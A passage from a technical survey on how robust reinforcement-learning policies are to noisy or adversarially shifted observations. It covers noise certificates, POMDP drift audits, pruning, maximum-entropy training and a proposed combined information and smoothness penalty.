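where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a shift of half a standard deviation this is 0.20. If returns lie between 0 and R_max, the attack can then lower the noisy policy's expected return by at most 0.20·R_max. Li and colleagues use a sharper optimisation and extend it to the entropic risk.

Noise helps when the policy jumps, but it gave no protection in the scalar example because the policy there was already smooth. For the robot that applies a full push towards its mark, a 1 cm shift in the position reading can change the push by 2. If the robot adds noise of 10 cm to the reading, the same shift changes its average push by at most 0.08, and its action still carries 0.87 bits about the position. Where the noise enters matters more here than how many bits it removes. The earlier version with random errors everywhere carried only 0.5 bits, yet the same shift changed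 its average push by 1.56.

The certificate is weaker than the state-adversarial process requires. Its derivation assumes that the adversary alters only the first reading, and the limit on the attack covers the whole episode. In the Lunar Lander test, σ was 0.05. Shifting every reading by 0.02 over 100 steps gives a total of 0.2 (the square root of the summed squares). For that total, the formula gives a distance of 0.95, which means the attacked runs could be almost unrelated to the normal ones.

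Training with some aversion to risk raised the certified returns, particularly for larger attacks, but too much aversion lowered them. Li and colleagues explain this with the example of a machine that wears out. A risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to change the decision, but repairing it far too early wastes money.

### Auditing a policy for sensor drift

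Sensors also deteriorate without an adversary. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, described earlier, gives a method for finding how much drift a given policy can tolerate. Allowing a larger change in the sensor model never raises the worst-case value, so the method can find the limit by binary search.

Tolerances differ greatly between problems. In Tiger, where an agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger, a change of 0.015 in the probabilities is enough to reduce the policy's value by 25%. In a small RockSample problem, where a rover decides which rocks to collect, the same relative loss requires a change of 0.71. Two inspection policies each passed about one faulty part in 100, but the one designed for a 90% accurate machine tolerated much more additional error than the one designed for a 99% accurate machine.

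To audit an information penalty, the designer would solve the problem for several values of λ and find the tolerable drift for each policy. The method needs a policy with finitely many memory states. The five-cell lava problem is small enough for this, since five moves with five possible readings allow only a few thousand histories. The designer would also have to model the encoder's randomness as part of the system.

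The threshold would determine the result, as the fielder example shows. Suppose the sensor reverses a fraction p of its readings, and the audit measures the largest tolerable p.

| λ | Wrong steps, sound sensor | Largest p if wrong steps may rise by 10 points | Largest p if wrong steps may not exceed 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 29% |
| 1 | 27% | 22% | 7% |
| 4 | 44% | 80% | none |

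The fielder with the strongest penalty looks the most robust when measured against its own nominal performance, but it fails a fixed standard even with a sound sensor. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* measures the loss from each policy's own nominal value, so a designer comparing values of λ would need to set the allowed loss separately for each policy. The method also assumes that readings with zero probability in the design remain impossible. The designer must therefore give wrong readings a small probability before auditing a policy designed for a perfect sensor.

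### Pruning

Pruning simplifies a network by setting some of its weights to zero. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the damage from an attack by a product of the sizes of the network's weight matrices. Removing a weight cannot increase any of those sizes, so it cannot loosen the bound. Andam and colleagues later corrected a constant in the formula, but the correction is only about 1% at a discount factor of 0.99 and does not affect this argument.

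A network's actual robustness can still get worse when the product of its weight matrices' norms falls. Suppose a network has two identical hidden units and subtracts one from the other. Its output is always zero, so no false reading can affect it. Cutting one of the two connections to the output makes the network respond to the reading. Its sensitivity rises from 0 to 1, while the product of the norms falls from 2 to 1.4.

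Moderate pruning helped in the experiments. The best results came from removing 30–50% of the weights on Hopper and Walker2d and 50–70% on HalfCheetah. Returns under attack were then 1.1 to 1.6 times those of an unpruned network trained with the smoothness penalty. On Walker2d, robustness collapsed when more than 50% of the weights were removed. Pedley and colleagues chose the pruning level with the highest average of normal and attacked returns as the best. This choice favours pruning somewhat. They also did not use attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

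Pruning also does not limit information, because a network with a single nonzero weight can pass on a reading exactly. Any protection it gives comes from lower sensitivity, as with the low-gain controller in the scalar example.

### Maximum-entropy training

Maximum-entropy training rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. With finitely many actions, this is Pacelli and Majumdar's penalty from 2021 with a uniform default, and so a bottleneck on the action. On average, the charge equals

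I(x;u) + D(overall action distribution ‖ uniform distribution).

The second term does not depend on sensing, so it applies in full even to a policy that always takes the same action and therefore uses no information.

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an entropy reward makes policies more robust to observation noise. They trained PPO policies to control chaotic systems, ten at each of five entropy settings, and added Gaussian noise to the observations. Policies trained with the entropy reward were more robust. This is a fair test of the entropy reward because the algorithm was kept fixed, but the measure compares each policy with its own noise-free performance, which can make a policy that performs worse without noise look better than it is.

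In the results above, however, SAC held up well under attack only on Hopper and collapsed on the other three tasks. Even uniform random error within the same radius cut its return on Ant from 6,583 to 996, while PPO's barely changed, from 5,628 to 5,586. SAC and PPO differ in more than the entropy reward, so these figures do not isolate its effect, but they do show that maximum-entropy training is not a dependable defence against corrupted observations.

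### Testing the two penalties together

Neither Andam and colleagues nor *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* tests an information penalty. Eysenbach and colleagues did not test their information-limited HalfCheetah and Ant policies against trained attackers, so their results are not comparable with the returns under attack given above.

A designer could combine the two penalties by minimising

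expected cost + λ·I(y;z) + κ·(average over y of the largest D( p(z|y) ‖ p(z|y′) ) for y′ within ε of y),

where κ is the weight on smoothness. For a Gaussian encoder with a fixed spread σ, each divergence is the squared distance between the two means divided by 2σ². By the data-processing inequality, the action distributions cannot diverge more than the representations do. Controlling the encoder is therefore enough to apply the bound of Andam and colleagues.

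Training would have to search for the worst nearby reading at every update, and it would need a way to set two weights, λ and κ. The program could adjust λ to meet an information budget in bits and κ to meet a tolerated loss. The attackers would also have to average over the encoder's noise. Andam and colleagues needed about 1,380 processor-hours to attack one method on one task, so testing five information budgets on three tasks would take roughly 20,700 processor-hours.

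The essential baseline is a policy trained with only the smoothness penalty that achieves the same nominal return. Moving the encoder's means closer together reduces both the smoothness penalty and the information penalty, so without this baseline, an improvement under attack could be due to lower sensitivity rather than to keeping less information.
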